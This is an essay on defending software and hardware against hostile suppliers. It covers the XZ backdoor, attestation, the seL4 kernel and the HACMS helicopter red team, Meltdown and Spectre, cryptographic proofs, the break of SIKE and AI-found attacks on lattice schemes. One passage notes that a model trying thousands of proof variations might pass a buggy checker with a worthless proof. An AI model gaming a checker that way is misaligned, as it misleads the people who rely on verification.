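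Reproducible builds wouldn't have exposed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built from the release archive would have got the same infected library. Building from the repository would have left out the script that activated the backdoor, but Jia Tan could have put the script there too, where somebody would have been more likely to read it. With reproducible builds, users no longer have to trust the computer that compiled the program, but they still have to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the source.

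A signature or a provenance record shows where a file came from. SolarWinds' signature was genuine, and those on XZ apparently were too. Liguori (2024) argued in *Re*, a message in the discussion of Freund's report, that the attacker clearly had the signing key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes adding reviews by several people, public logs of every signature and sandbox tests of each module. A log would have correctly recorded that a maintainer had released XZ. Requiring several reviewers would have made Jia Tan's task harder, but Jia Tan may have run a group of fake accounts and could have tried to supply one of the reviewers. The sandbox tests might not have helped much either. Freund found that the backdoor stayed inactive unless OpenSSH started under particular conditions, and that it seemed to detect some debugging tools.

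Using independent suppliers helps most when an attacker has to defeat all of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies facing the most capable states, requires links between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. If each device has an independent 5 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.25 percent. If both also contain the same chip, which has a 1 percent chance of a backdoor that defeats either device, the chance that an attacker can defeat both devices rises to more than 1 percent, and the owner depends mainly on a chip supplier they may not know about.

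Using more suppliers for parts that handle unencrypted secrets can weaken security. Suppose an AI company buys half its processors from each of two suppliers, and each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being hostile. Both kinds of processor have to work with the unencrypted model weights, so the chance that a hostile supplier can read them is almost 10 percent.

Open hardware lets outsiders read a chip's design, so they don't have to rely on the designer's account of it. But design software turns the design into the pattern the factory uses, and this software could add a circuit, as Thompson's compiler added a password. The factory could also change the pattern, as the breaker suggested in the server game. Wheeler's test might help with the design software, but a buyer can't compare a finished chip with its design byte by byte.

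Attestation can reduce how much customers must trust a cloud operator. A processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that its maker built in. A customer can check the signature before sending any data, and the processor keeps the data encrypted in memory so that the operator can't read it. Customers must instead trust the processor's maker and trust that nobody has extracted the key. A signed measurement also doesn't show that the software is free of vulnerabilities or that the chip has no hidden circuit.

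In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack they named TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board and recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. Manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, so the draft standard asks for AI processors with their own tamper protection. It advises AI companies to negotiate with chip makers early because such features take years to develop. Until these processors are available, attestation protects customers best against an operator who attacks only through software, but the operator's staff can also open the server.

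## Designs that do not depend on foreseeing the attack

Most remedies for a hostile supplier move the owner's trust from one party to another. A designer can also reduce the number of things that have to work for the system to be secure. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2017) writes that programmers with ordinary paranoia imagine attacks and try to block each one. People with a security mindset, a term he takes from Bruce Schneier, also look for the assumptions the system's safety depends on and try to remove them, even if they can't think of an attack.

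In one of his examples, companies sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which included bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have thought of this attack and dismissed it as unlikely. Somebody with a security mindset would have used an address the company controlled, so that the likelihood of the attack didn't matter.

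### Storing a password

A website has to check its users' passwords, and the simplest way is to keep a file of them. To stop a thief from reading the file, a programmer might hide it in a specially protected part of the disk, but this takes special code that few people use, so it may contain bugs that nobody has noticed. Encrypting the file doesn't help much either, because the computer has to decrypt it to check a password. The key is therefore on the same machine, and the thief may be able to steal both.

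Yudkowsky's preferred design stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who reads the file can't log in by typing a hash. The designer no longer has to assume that the file stays secret, but does have to assume that the function is hard to reverse.

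Someone who prefers hiding things might encrypt the key too, then encrypt that key, and end up with seven keys in different places. If a thief had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in 10 million. But a thief who has found two has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, which gives them the other five. If there is a 2 percent chance that such a method exists, the thief's chance of success is at least 2 percent however many keys there are. The code that hides the extra keys may contain the bug that makes the method possible.

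Yudkowsky still recommends protecting the file of hashes as a second line of defence. A commenter on his dialogue, niconiconi, adds that splitting a secret works well if the parts are independent, for example if several people in different places each hold a share. The same condition applied to buying encryption devices from different suppliers.

Another commenter, daozaich, a former security consultant, thinks the standard way of logging in with hashed passwords is still horrible. The browser sends the password itself, and the site hashes it on arrival. The password is therefore briefly in the server's memory, where a leak could expose it, and a user who types it into a fake site gives it away. A thief with the file of hashes can also test guesses on their own computers, and daozaich estimates that they would recover any password with less than 45 bits of randomness. Forty-five bits allow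 about 35 trillion possibilities, which a thief trying 10 billion a second would get through in an hour.

This objection exposes a weakness in an exercise at the end of *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, in which designers replace hopes with facts they can check. For example, "nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of randomness, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries". If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is less than one in a thousand. The limit on tries depends on how often the login page allows a guess, how long the attack lasts and how many connections the attacker opens. But a thief who has the hashes can test guesses without the login page, so the limit fails after a theft, which is when the hashes were supposed to keep the passwords safe.

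daozaich sketches a design in which the site first proves to the browser that it is genuine, and the browser then proves that it knows the password without sending it. He considered the cryptography solved, but complained that nobody used it and doubted that browser makers and websites would ever coordinate on one scheme. Removing an assumption can require the cooperation of people who gain little from the change.

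A third commenter, John Maxwell, argues that most software is insecure because companies lack even ordinary paranoia. Attackers got into one of his employers' sites because an engineer used the standard function for printing text instead of the one that removes dangerous characters. A text search of the code would have found the mistake. He is probably right about most companies, though not about one that a capable state has singled out.

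### Building with fewer assumptions

The most direct way to remove assumptions is to shrink the trusted computing base. At Ablon and Bogart's bug rates for thoroughly reviewed code, a core of 10,000 lines would contain at most 20 bugs and possibly none.

Designers can also replace block-lists, such as the firewall rules against the React flaw, with allow-lists, which reject anything the designer has not approved. If a form accepts only eight digits for a date, there are just 100 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. An attack that nobody has thought of fails unless it consists of eight digits. But an incomplete list also blocks legitimate users, and each complaint is a reason to make the list longer. Yudkowsky wants the same rule for advanced AI. A system that discovers a new ability should wait for an operator to approve its use, because an operator who has to notice the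 danger and press a stop button may be too slow.

An attacker can't abuse a feature that doesn't exist. C programs print text with a function called printf, which can also write to memory if the text contains the code %n. An attacker who controls the text can use this to change the program's data. The manuals for Linux and macOS warn about the danger, but the feature still works. OpenBSD removed it and shuts down any program that tries to use it, according to an OpenBSD user commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue. OpenBSD also lets a program declare which system functions it needs, and ends the program if it calls any other. An intruder who takes over a program that has given up network access can't use it to open a connection.

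Designers can separate the parts of a system so that a break-in to one doesn't spread to the others. The separation is only as strong as the mechanism that enforces it, usually the operating system.

### seL4 and its proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that enforces separation, and it controls memory and every program's access to it. seL4 is a kernel that does very little else. A program on seL4 can use a resource, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the resource with a set of rights over it. Without the capability, the program cannot even refer to the resource, so an attacker has no request to disguise.

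Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain what researchers have proved about this kernel. They began with a specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel may do in response to every possible call. The main theorem compares it with the kernel's code, written in C:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

For every input, including those no tester would try, the code does only what the specification allows. This rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, because the specification doesn't allow them.

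A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad, so the researchers proved three more properties. If the system's owner sets the access rules suitably, no program can gain more access than the rules give it. No program can change data without permission, and none can learn another program's data without permission. Within the model, these theorems apply to every program that could run on seL4, including malicious ones that nobody has written yet, so the designers don't have to foresee the attack.

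The proof took considerable work. When the researchers first completed the main proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the low-level language closest to machine instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was itself 200,000 lines long, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4. By 2015 the proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines as the researchers added features and theorems.

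Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools. The group thinks it could repeat the work in less than ten. It found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them after the main verification work had begun. The total is about 18 bugs per 1,000 lines, near the top of the range that Ablon and Bogart cite for ordinary code, so verification removed real flaws from a program that experts had written with great care.

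If verification effort grew in proportion to size, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years at the original rate, or 1,150 at the rate the group expects for a second attempt. Large programs would probably take even more, because their parts interact in more ways. The practical choice is therefore to verify a small part and make the rest depend on it.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof also assumes that the unverified assembly code is correct and that the hardware works as documented and hasn't been tampered with. seL4's website lists further assumptions about the code that starts the kernel and about direct memory access, which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. A hostile chip supplier could therefore defeat seL4 without contradicting the theorem.

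According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool can now check that the compiled kernel matches the C code on some types of processor, so the owner no longer needs to trust the compiler there. A backdoor like Thompson's would make this check fail. But when Klein and colleagues wrote, the complete set of proofs applied to only one of the six types of processor that seL4 ran on.

### A helicopter under attack

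In 2013 a red team of professional testers working for DARPA, the American military research agency, attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The testers gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked. The test was part of a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which then tried to make the same helicopter secure.

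The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the motors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The original mission software was one large application on Linux, so a flaw in any part of it could give an attacker everything.

Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, rebuilt this software in stages, which Klein and colleagues describe in simplified form. First, the engineers put the whole application in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This did nothing for security, but it let them divide the application into compartments that could communicate only through channels they had chosen. Then they rewrote the critical parts, including the encryption, as small separate programs in a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software, which everyone expected to have flaws, stayed on ordinary Linux in its own compartment.

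This arrangement removed a lot of code from the trusted computing base. The networking program, for example, was unverified C. An attacker who took it over could alter messages from the ground, but couldn't forge a valid command because the messages were encrypted and the program didn't have the keys.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter as it flew over hills in Arizona. The testers had all the code and documentation, and the researchers gave them full control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken in. The testers had also prepared a virus that could enter through the USB port the helicopter used to store flight data, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight. A safety pilot on board never touched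 the controls. DARPA's account mentions two pilots and describes their presence as a sign of how confident the team had become.

This is better evidence than most security tests provide, because testers attacked the same type of helicopter before and after the change and had more help the second time. It is still only one red team's failure to get through. The test also measured whether the compartments would contain an intruder, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of attack, such as one from a hostile chip. Only a small part of the software was covered by a proof.

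An attacker could still misuse the channels that the design allows. The camera can lock on to a place on the ground, which the helicopter then circles. An intruder in the camera's compartment could send false coordinates, and seL4 would deliver them correctly. Klein and colleagues note that the mission software therefore has to check whatever the camera sends. The kernel's proof does not cover whether those checks are adequate.

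HACMS also produced a quadcopter, which hackers at the DEF CON security conference spent a few days trying and failing to take over. In the conventional version, an attacker could get in through the camera, overwrite the encryption keys and fly the craft away. The failed attempts tell us little about what a state could do with a year, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* goes too far in calling the verified version unhackable.

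### Failures outside the proof

In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that let programs read secrets on most modern computers without using any flaw in the software. Both exploited the way processors save time by doing work before it is clear whether the results will be needed.

In Meltdown, the attacker's program tries to read a byte of memory that belongs to the kernel. The processor blocks the read, but an affected chip keeps computing with the byte for a moment before the block takes effect. Suppose the byte is 83. In that moment, the program uses the byte to choose which of 256 memory locations to load, so it loads location 83. The processor then cancels this work, but a copy of location 83 remains in the cache, a small store of recently used data that is faster than main memory. The program then times a read of each of the 256 locations. Location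 83 is the fastest to read, which reveals that the secret byte was 83. The attacker can repeat this for as many bytes as they want.

Spectre makes another program leak its secrets. The attacker first makes a certain check succeed repeatedly. When the check should fail, the processor still predicts success and runs ahead into code that handles a secret, which leaves a similar trace in the cache.

The software could be perfectly correct under both Meltdown and Spectre, because the instructions gave the results that the processor's manual promised. Only the instructions' timing revealed the secret, and the seL4 specification doesn't describe timing. Klein and colleagues state that their proof of confidentiality leaves out timing channels. The theorem about changing data without permission is unaffected, because Meltdown and Spectre only read data, but that does little for a company whose main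 worry is that someone will copy its model weights.

Writing down the assumptions helped here, since anyone who read the list knew that timing was a weak point, but readers couldn't predict from it which attack would come. Operating system makers responded to Meltdown by keeping most kernel memory out of reach while ordinary programs run, another repair made after researchers found the attack.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking systematically for such failures in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs.

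| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A user could hide a second command inside the first |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program after an interruption |
| Specification | 2 | Disabling the handling of duplicate requests didn't make the proof fail |
| The protocols that the proofs were about | 0 | |

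The hidden command worked much like the search-box attack on the shop's website. Verdi used line breaks and spaces to separate commands, and nothing prevented a user's text from containing them. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One of these occurred in code generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, which the proof didn't rule out because it covered the program's answers but not its memory use.

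The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, since these protocols are notoriously difficult and mature unverified systems have many such bugs. A study of compilers mentioned in MIT lecture notes also found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had no shim bugs.

Attackers can use these results to decide where to look, and so can defenders, who have much less code to examine than before. The interfaces where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, and a testing tool they built for these interfaces could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They warn against generalising from three prototypes, and they may have missed bugs elsewhere, but a careful team can review and test a few hundred lines thoroughly.

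### AI and the cost of proofs

Klein and colleagues say that verification has to take less effort before it can become widespread. AI models might reduce that effort, because they don't have to be trustworthy to write useful proofs. A proof checker goes through every step, so if a model produces a hundred wrong proofs for each correct one, the wrong ones only waste computing time. If AI did 99 percent of the work on the million-line program, the human effort would fall from the 1,150 person-years to about 12.

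The checker then has to be very reliable. Two of the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make a tool approve incorrect programs. A person writing one proof is unlikely to run into such a bug by accident, but a model that tries thousands of variations until one passes is more likely to, and the resulting worthless proof might go unnoticed.

People would also still have to decide what to prove. Fonseca and colleagues switched off IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include such protection. Users might well have assumed that it did. An AI model that writes the program, the specification and the proof could make all three consistent with each other but not with what the user wants,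 so somebody has to read the specification and understand what it leaves out. Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues that specifications are rarely complete and that code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever writes it, human or language model.

The bugs in the three prototypes suggest that once proofs take little effort, the bottleneck may be accurate descriptions of the layers beneath the verified code, more than specifications of the code itself. Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, and neither made the existing servers misbehave. Eleven came from wrong assumptions about networks, disks and memory. Easier proofs could help with many of these, because developers could verify the shim layer as well, and Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verified communication code alone would have prevented about half of them. But each extension needs an accurate description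 of the next layer down, and for a commercial processor, the manufacturer owns that description and publishes only part of it.

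## Cryptography and the assumption that no attack exists

The helicopter was also protected by its encryption, which even a complete description of the processor would not cover. An attacker who controlled the networking program couldn't forge commands without the keys, provided the encryption was sound. Whether encryption is sound is a mathematical question, and cryptographers have their own kind of proof for it.

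### Every method within a budget

AES, the standard cipher for files and messages, often uses a 128-bit key. An attacker with unlimited time can try every key, so AES can't be secure against an unrestricted attacker. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, and a billion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

Cryptographers therefore assume a limit on the attacker's computing power but not on the methods the attacker might think of. They call a scheme secure for a budget of *t* steps and a probability ε if every method that takes at most *t* steps succeeds with probability at most ε. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ possible 128-bit AES keys has a one in 2⁴⁸ chance of finding the right one, or about one in 280 trillion. AES is secure at that level only if no method within the same budget does better, including methods nobody has thought of.

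Nobody can examine all these methods one by one, so cryptographers use a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attacker into a program that solves some mathematical problem. If no program can solve the problem within the budget, no such attacker exists.

Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has a short reduction. The recipient multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product *N*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. To read the message, the recipient has to find a number whose square leaves the same remainder, which is easy for anyone who knows the primes. Rabin showed that anyone who can do this without knowing the primes can also find them.

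Suppose *N* is 77. Someone who wants to factor it, the solver, picks 10, squares it to get 100, and is left with a remainder of 23. The solver gives 23 to the attacker, who can supposedly read any message. In this arithmetic 23 has four square roots, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the attacker can't tell which one the solver started with. If the attacker answers 45, the solver subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If the answer is 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11. The answers 10 and 67 are no help. A successful attacker therefore gives away the primes half the time:

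P(attacker reads a random message) ≤ 2 × P(solver factors *N*)

The attacker's chance of reading the message is at most twice the solver's chance of factoring *N*, and the solver does little computation beyond running the attacker. So if no method within the computing limit has more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of factoring *N*, no attacker with nearly the same limit has more than a two-in-a-trillion chance of reading the message.

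Other schemes have the same inequality with a different multiplier in place of 2, and a large multiplier makes the guarantee much weaker. If the multiplier is a billion, limiting the solver's chance of success to one in a trillion still allows the attacker a chance of up to one in a thousand.

The guarantee also covers only the kinds of access that the definition gives the attacker. Rabin's proof protects against an eavesdropper, but not against an attacker who can trick the owner of *N* into decrypting numbers of the attacker's choice. Such an attacker can follow the factoring method in the proof, using the owner to find the square roots, and will probably have the primes after a few tries.

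A real computer can also reveal information that the mathematical description leaves out. In late 2023, researchers at the security firm Cryspen reported two flaws in implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, according to Tech Monitor's *Vulnerabilities reported in post-quantum encryption algorithm*. The time that certain divisions took could reveal the key, a timing leak like the one in Meltdown.

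### What the proof leaves unproved

Nobody has proved that factoring, or any other problem behind a public-key scheme, is hard. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. The belief that a problem is hard is called a hardness assumption.

In practice, cryptographers judge a scheme by the most effective attack they know, as the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti explains in Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. They choose keys large enough to make that attack impractical, then add a margin. So the reduction protects against unknown attacks on the scheme only if there are no unknown attacks on the underlying problem.

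This is still a large improvement on defending against a list of known exploits. Many schemes can rely on one problem, and anyone can study it without access to a victim's computer. A mathematician who solved it would become famous by publishing the solution, but an intelligence service would keep it secret. Decades without a published solution are therefore stronger evidence that academics haven't solved the problem than that governments haven't.

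### A cipher that needs no assumption

The one-time pad is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. To send the digit 7, the sender adds a random secret digit, say 5, and keeps only the last digit of the sum, which is 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 can't rule out any digit as the message. The message was 7 if the secret digit was 5, 8 if it was 4, and so on. All ten secret digits were equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help.

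Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. He also proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as much random key as message, which is why few people use one. To encrypt the 140 gigabytes of model weights mentioned at the start, the owner would need 140 gigabytes of random key and a safe way to get it to the recipient. A courier who can safely carry the key could usually carry the weights instead. The method mainly suits parties that can exchange a key before they know what they will need to say, such as an embassy and its government.

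The two sides must never reuse a key. If they do, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key. American codebreakers read some Soviet spies' messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had reused pages of its pads. The pad also doesn't stop tampering. An attacker who knows that a payment starts with a 1 can add 8 to the first encrypted digit, and the recipient will read a 9.

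### SIKE

Two strangers on the internet have no shared one-time pad, so they use key agreement to settle on a secret key while others listen, and digital signatures to check who they are talking to. Cloudflare's *NIST’s pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that an algorithm Peter Shor discovered in 1994 would break nearly all the key agreement and signature schemes now in use, but needs a quantum computer to run. Quantum computers are still far too small for this. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15.

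NIST, the US standards institute, therefore held a competition for post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. One candidate, SIKE, had unusually small keys and was based on a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published an attack. It broke SIKE in under an hour on an ordinary computer, Tech Monitor reports, and an improved version took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

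SIKE's secret was a route through a huge network of elliptic curves, mathematical objects long used in cryptography. The route's start and end were public, but finding a route between two given curves seemed very hard. Each participant also had to publish where the route sent certain points on the starting curve, because the other side needed this information to finish the calculation. Castryck and Decru used it and a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to test a guess about part of the route.

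Suppose, to simplify, that a route has 137 steps with three choices at each. That makes about 10⁶⁵ possible routes. If an attacker can check each step separately, 411 tests are enough.

The theorem was 25 years old, but it came from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017, when he showed that the extra points helped an attacker against variants of the method with unusual settings, though his attack didn't work on SIKE. SIKE's designers had correctly proved that breaking it was as hard as solving a problem that included the points, but that problem was easy. The problem of finding a route without the extra points is still unbroken.

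SIKE's method was new, and relatively few people had studied it. HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours. The estimated number of steps needed to find a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the developer withdrew HAWK the next day.

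### Anthropic's lattice algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of them is relevant to two standards that NIST had already adopted, ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures.

ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Two exact equations are enough to find two unknown numbers. If each answer may be off by one, the solution is less certain. With hundreds of unknowns, the usual method multiplies the errors until they hide the solution. Geometrically, the wrong answers describe a point near a grid, and the attacker has to find the correct grid point nearby.

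The coefficients of so many equations take up a lot of space, so the designers gave them a structure. A table of 256 by 256 coefficients has 65,536 entries, but in ML-KEM, 256 of them determine the rest. Even so, setting up a key with the middle version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve scheme (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme without the structure, needs about 31,000 bytes.

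The structure might also help an attacker. Schneier (2024) noted in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had tried for decades to break lattice schemes with classical computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks. He was writing about a paper in which Yilei Chen claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Other researchers found an error within days, and Chen couldn't repair it.

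Anthropic's algorithm exploits the structure. Its approximate cost is given by CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), in which a group of outside cryptographers reviewed the work, as:

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

Here *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks along each side of the table, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers expected.

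Such an attack can be a breakthrough and still be useless. Suppose the best known attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*^(log₂ *n*). When *n* is 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁶⁴. When *n* is 4,096, the new attack is faster, taking 2¹¹⁴⁴ steps instead of 2²⁰⁴⁸, but nobody could carry out either.

ML-KEM always uses an *n* of 256 and reaches higher security levels by increasing *k*, and Anthropic's algorithm handles larger values of *k* badly. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve how the computation required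 grows with *k*.

Anthropic said that the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). The machine-checked proofs it published with the papers are good evidence that the theorems are true, but they don't establish how much computation an attack on real keys would take. The public depends mostly on the reviewers for that estimate, which also relied partly on AI models. One reviewer, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* credits with developing the algorithms behind both standards. He has an interest in the standards' survival, though he is also among the people best placed to notice a real threat.

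CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether improvements will make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The reviewers count this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. They ask AI companies to publish what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort they spent, since others can learn little from a failed search without knowing how thorough it was.

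The reviewers also mention that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems, and that slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices followed. They treat this as separate from Anthropic's result.

### The discoveries that nobody has published

On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of military and intelligence systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It didn't name the affected systems or describe the findings.

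The NSA's warning may not have been a response to Anthropic's papers, although it came two days after them and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented it as one. An anonymous US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to the report as carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't say which companies were involved, but the account fits the NSA's guidance, which leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

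The guidance tells operators to find and remove several older encryption methods that the government doesn't approve for these systems. It doesn't say that any of them has been broken, so the list isn't reliable evidence of what the companies found.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The statement doesn't rule out a narrow threat or a later one. Outsiders can't check the agencies' judgement as they can check Anthropic's papers, but they know that the agencies had consulted the companies and that the NSA rarely issues such warnings. Persichetti told Paoletto that he was fairly surprised to see the statement.

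Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also issued a statement that day strongly supporting the government's efforts to speed up the move to post-quantum standards. Their support shows that large suppliers are willing to make the change, but it is weak evidence of how serious the discoveries are, because several of them sell the cloud services and software that customers will have to upgrade.

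Keeping a discovery secret protects users only while the company that made the discovery can keep it safe. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal new code-breaking algorithms from the AI companies. An attacker who stole one would have the equivalent of a zero-day in every system that used the affected scheme.

### Why recorded data stays exposed

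After the React flaw, a site owner who installed the fix was protected against later attempts. But new encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, because the owner can't re-encrypt a copy that someone else holds. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it once they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this becomes a problem. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old scheme. Some data will be exposed too early if:

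*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a company needs five years to migrate to new encryption, and its designs must stay secret for 15 years after they are sent. If attackers can break the old encryption 12 years from now, they will be able to read designs sent just before the end of the migration eight years too soon. To avoid this, the company would have had to finish migrating three years ago. Nobody knows when attackers will be able to break the old encryption, and an unpublished mathematical discovery could bring that date forward without anyone building a better quantum computer.

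Signatures are usually less urgent, because a forged signature can't change a login from years ago. The exception is equipment that checks its firmware with a key built into the hardware. An attacker who could forge the firmware's signature could install an altered version that the device would accept as genuine. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists such devices among the NSA's priorities, because owners may be unable to update them later.

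### Combining and replacing schemes

CIRG argues against delaying the move to lattice schemes, even though Anthropic's attack has weakened the case for them. Quantum computers could break the existing schemes with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs, so waiting would leave people with the weaker option. The existing schemes may also be getting easier to break. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, a paper of 23 November described how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA, a widely used older scheme, more efficient.

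People can also use an old scheme and a new one together. In such a hybrid, two computers agree on one secret with each scheme and mix both secrets into the final key, so an attacker has to break both schemes. In 2023 Google's Chrome browser and the messaging app Signal both began combining Kyber with an elliptic-curve scheme. Google and Cloudflare had earlier tested SIKE in the same way, and when researchers broke SIKE, the elliptic-curve scheme still protected the test's users. But that scheme is now the only protection for any traffic that somebody recorded during the test, and a quantum computer could break it.

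A hybrid of a lattice scheme and an elliptic-curve scheme is therefore only as strong as the lattice scheme against a quantum attacker. CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations and wants NIST to standardise more kinds of scheme, even less efficient ones. The gain depends on the schemes failing independently, as it does with encryption devices from two suppliers, and this is harder to assume if the same AI models are searching for attacks on both. Hybrid signatures need extra care because a device that accepts either signature is easier to fool than one that accepts only the more secure of the two.

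The reviewers and the NSA also want algorithms to be replaceable, which is called crypto-agility. To achieve this, an organisation keeps a list of where it uses each scheme and builds its systems so that it can change the scheme without rebuilding everything else. The NSA asks for spare memory and processing power, since a replacement may need more of both. CBS News reports that the NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't upgrade soon.

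This flexibility can create vulnerabilities. If two computers can choose among several schemes, an attacker who alters their first messages may get them to choose the weakest. The FREAK attack of 2015 did this to web connections, using weak keys that servers still supported because of American export rules from the 1990s. An owner who adds new schemes also has to remove the old ones.

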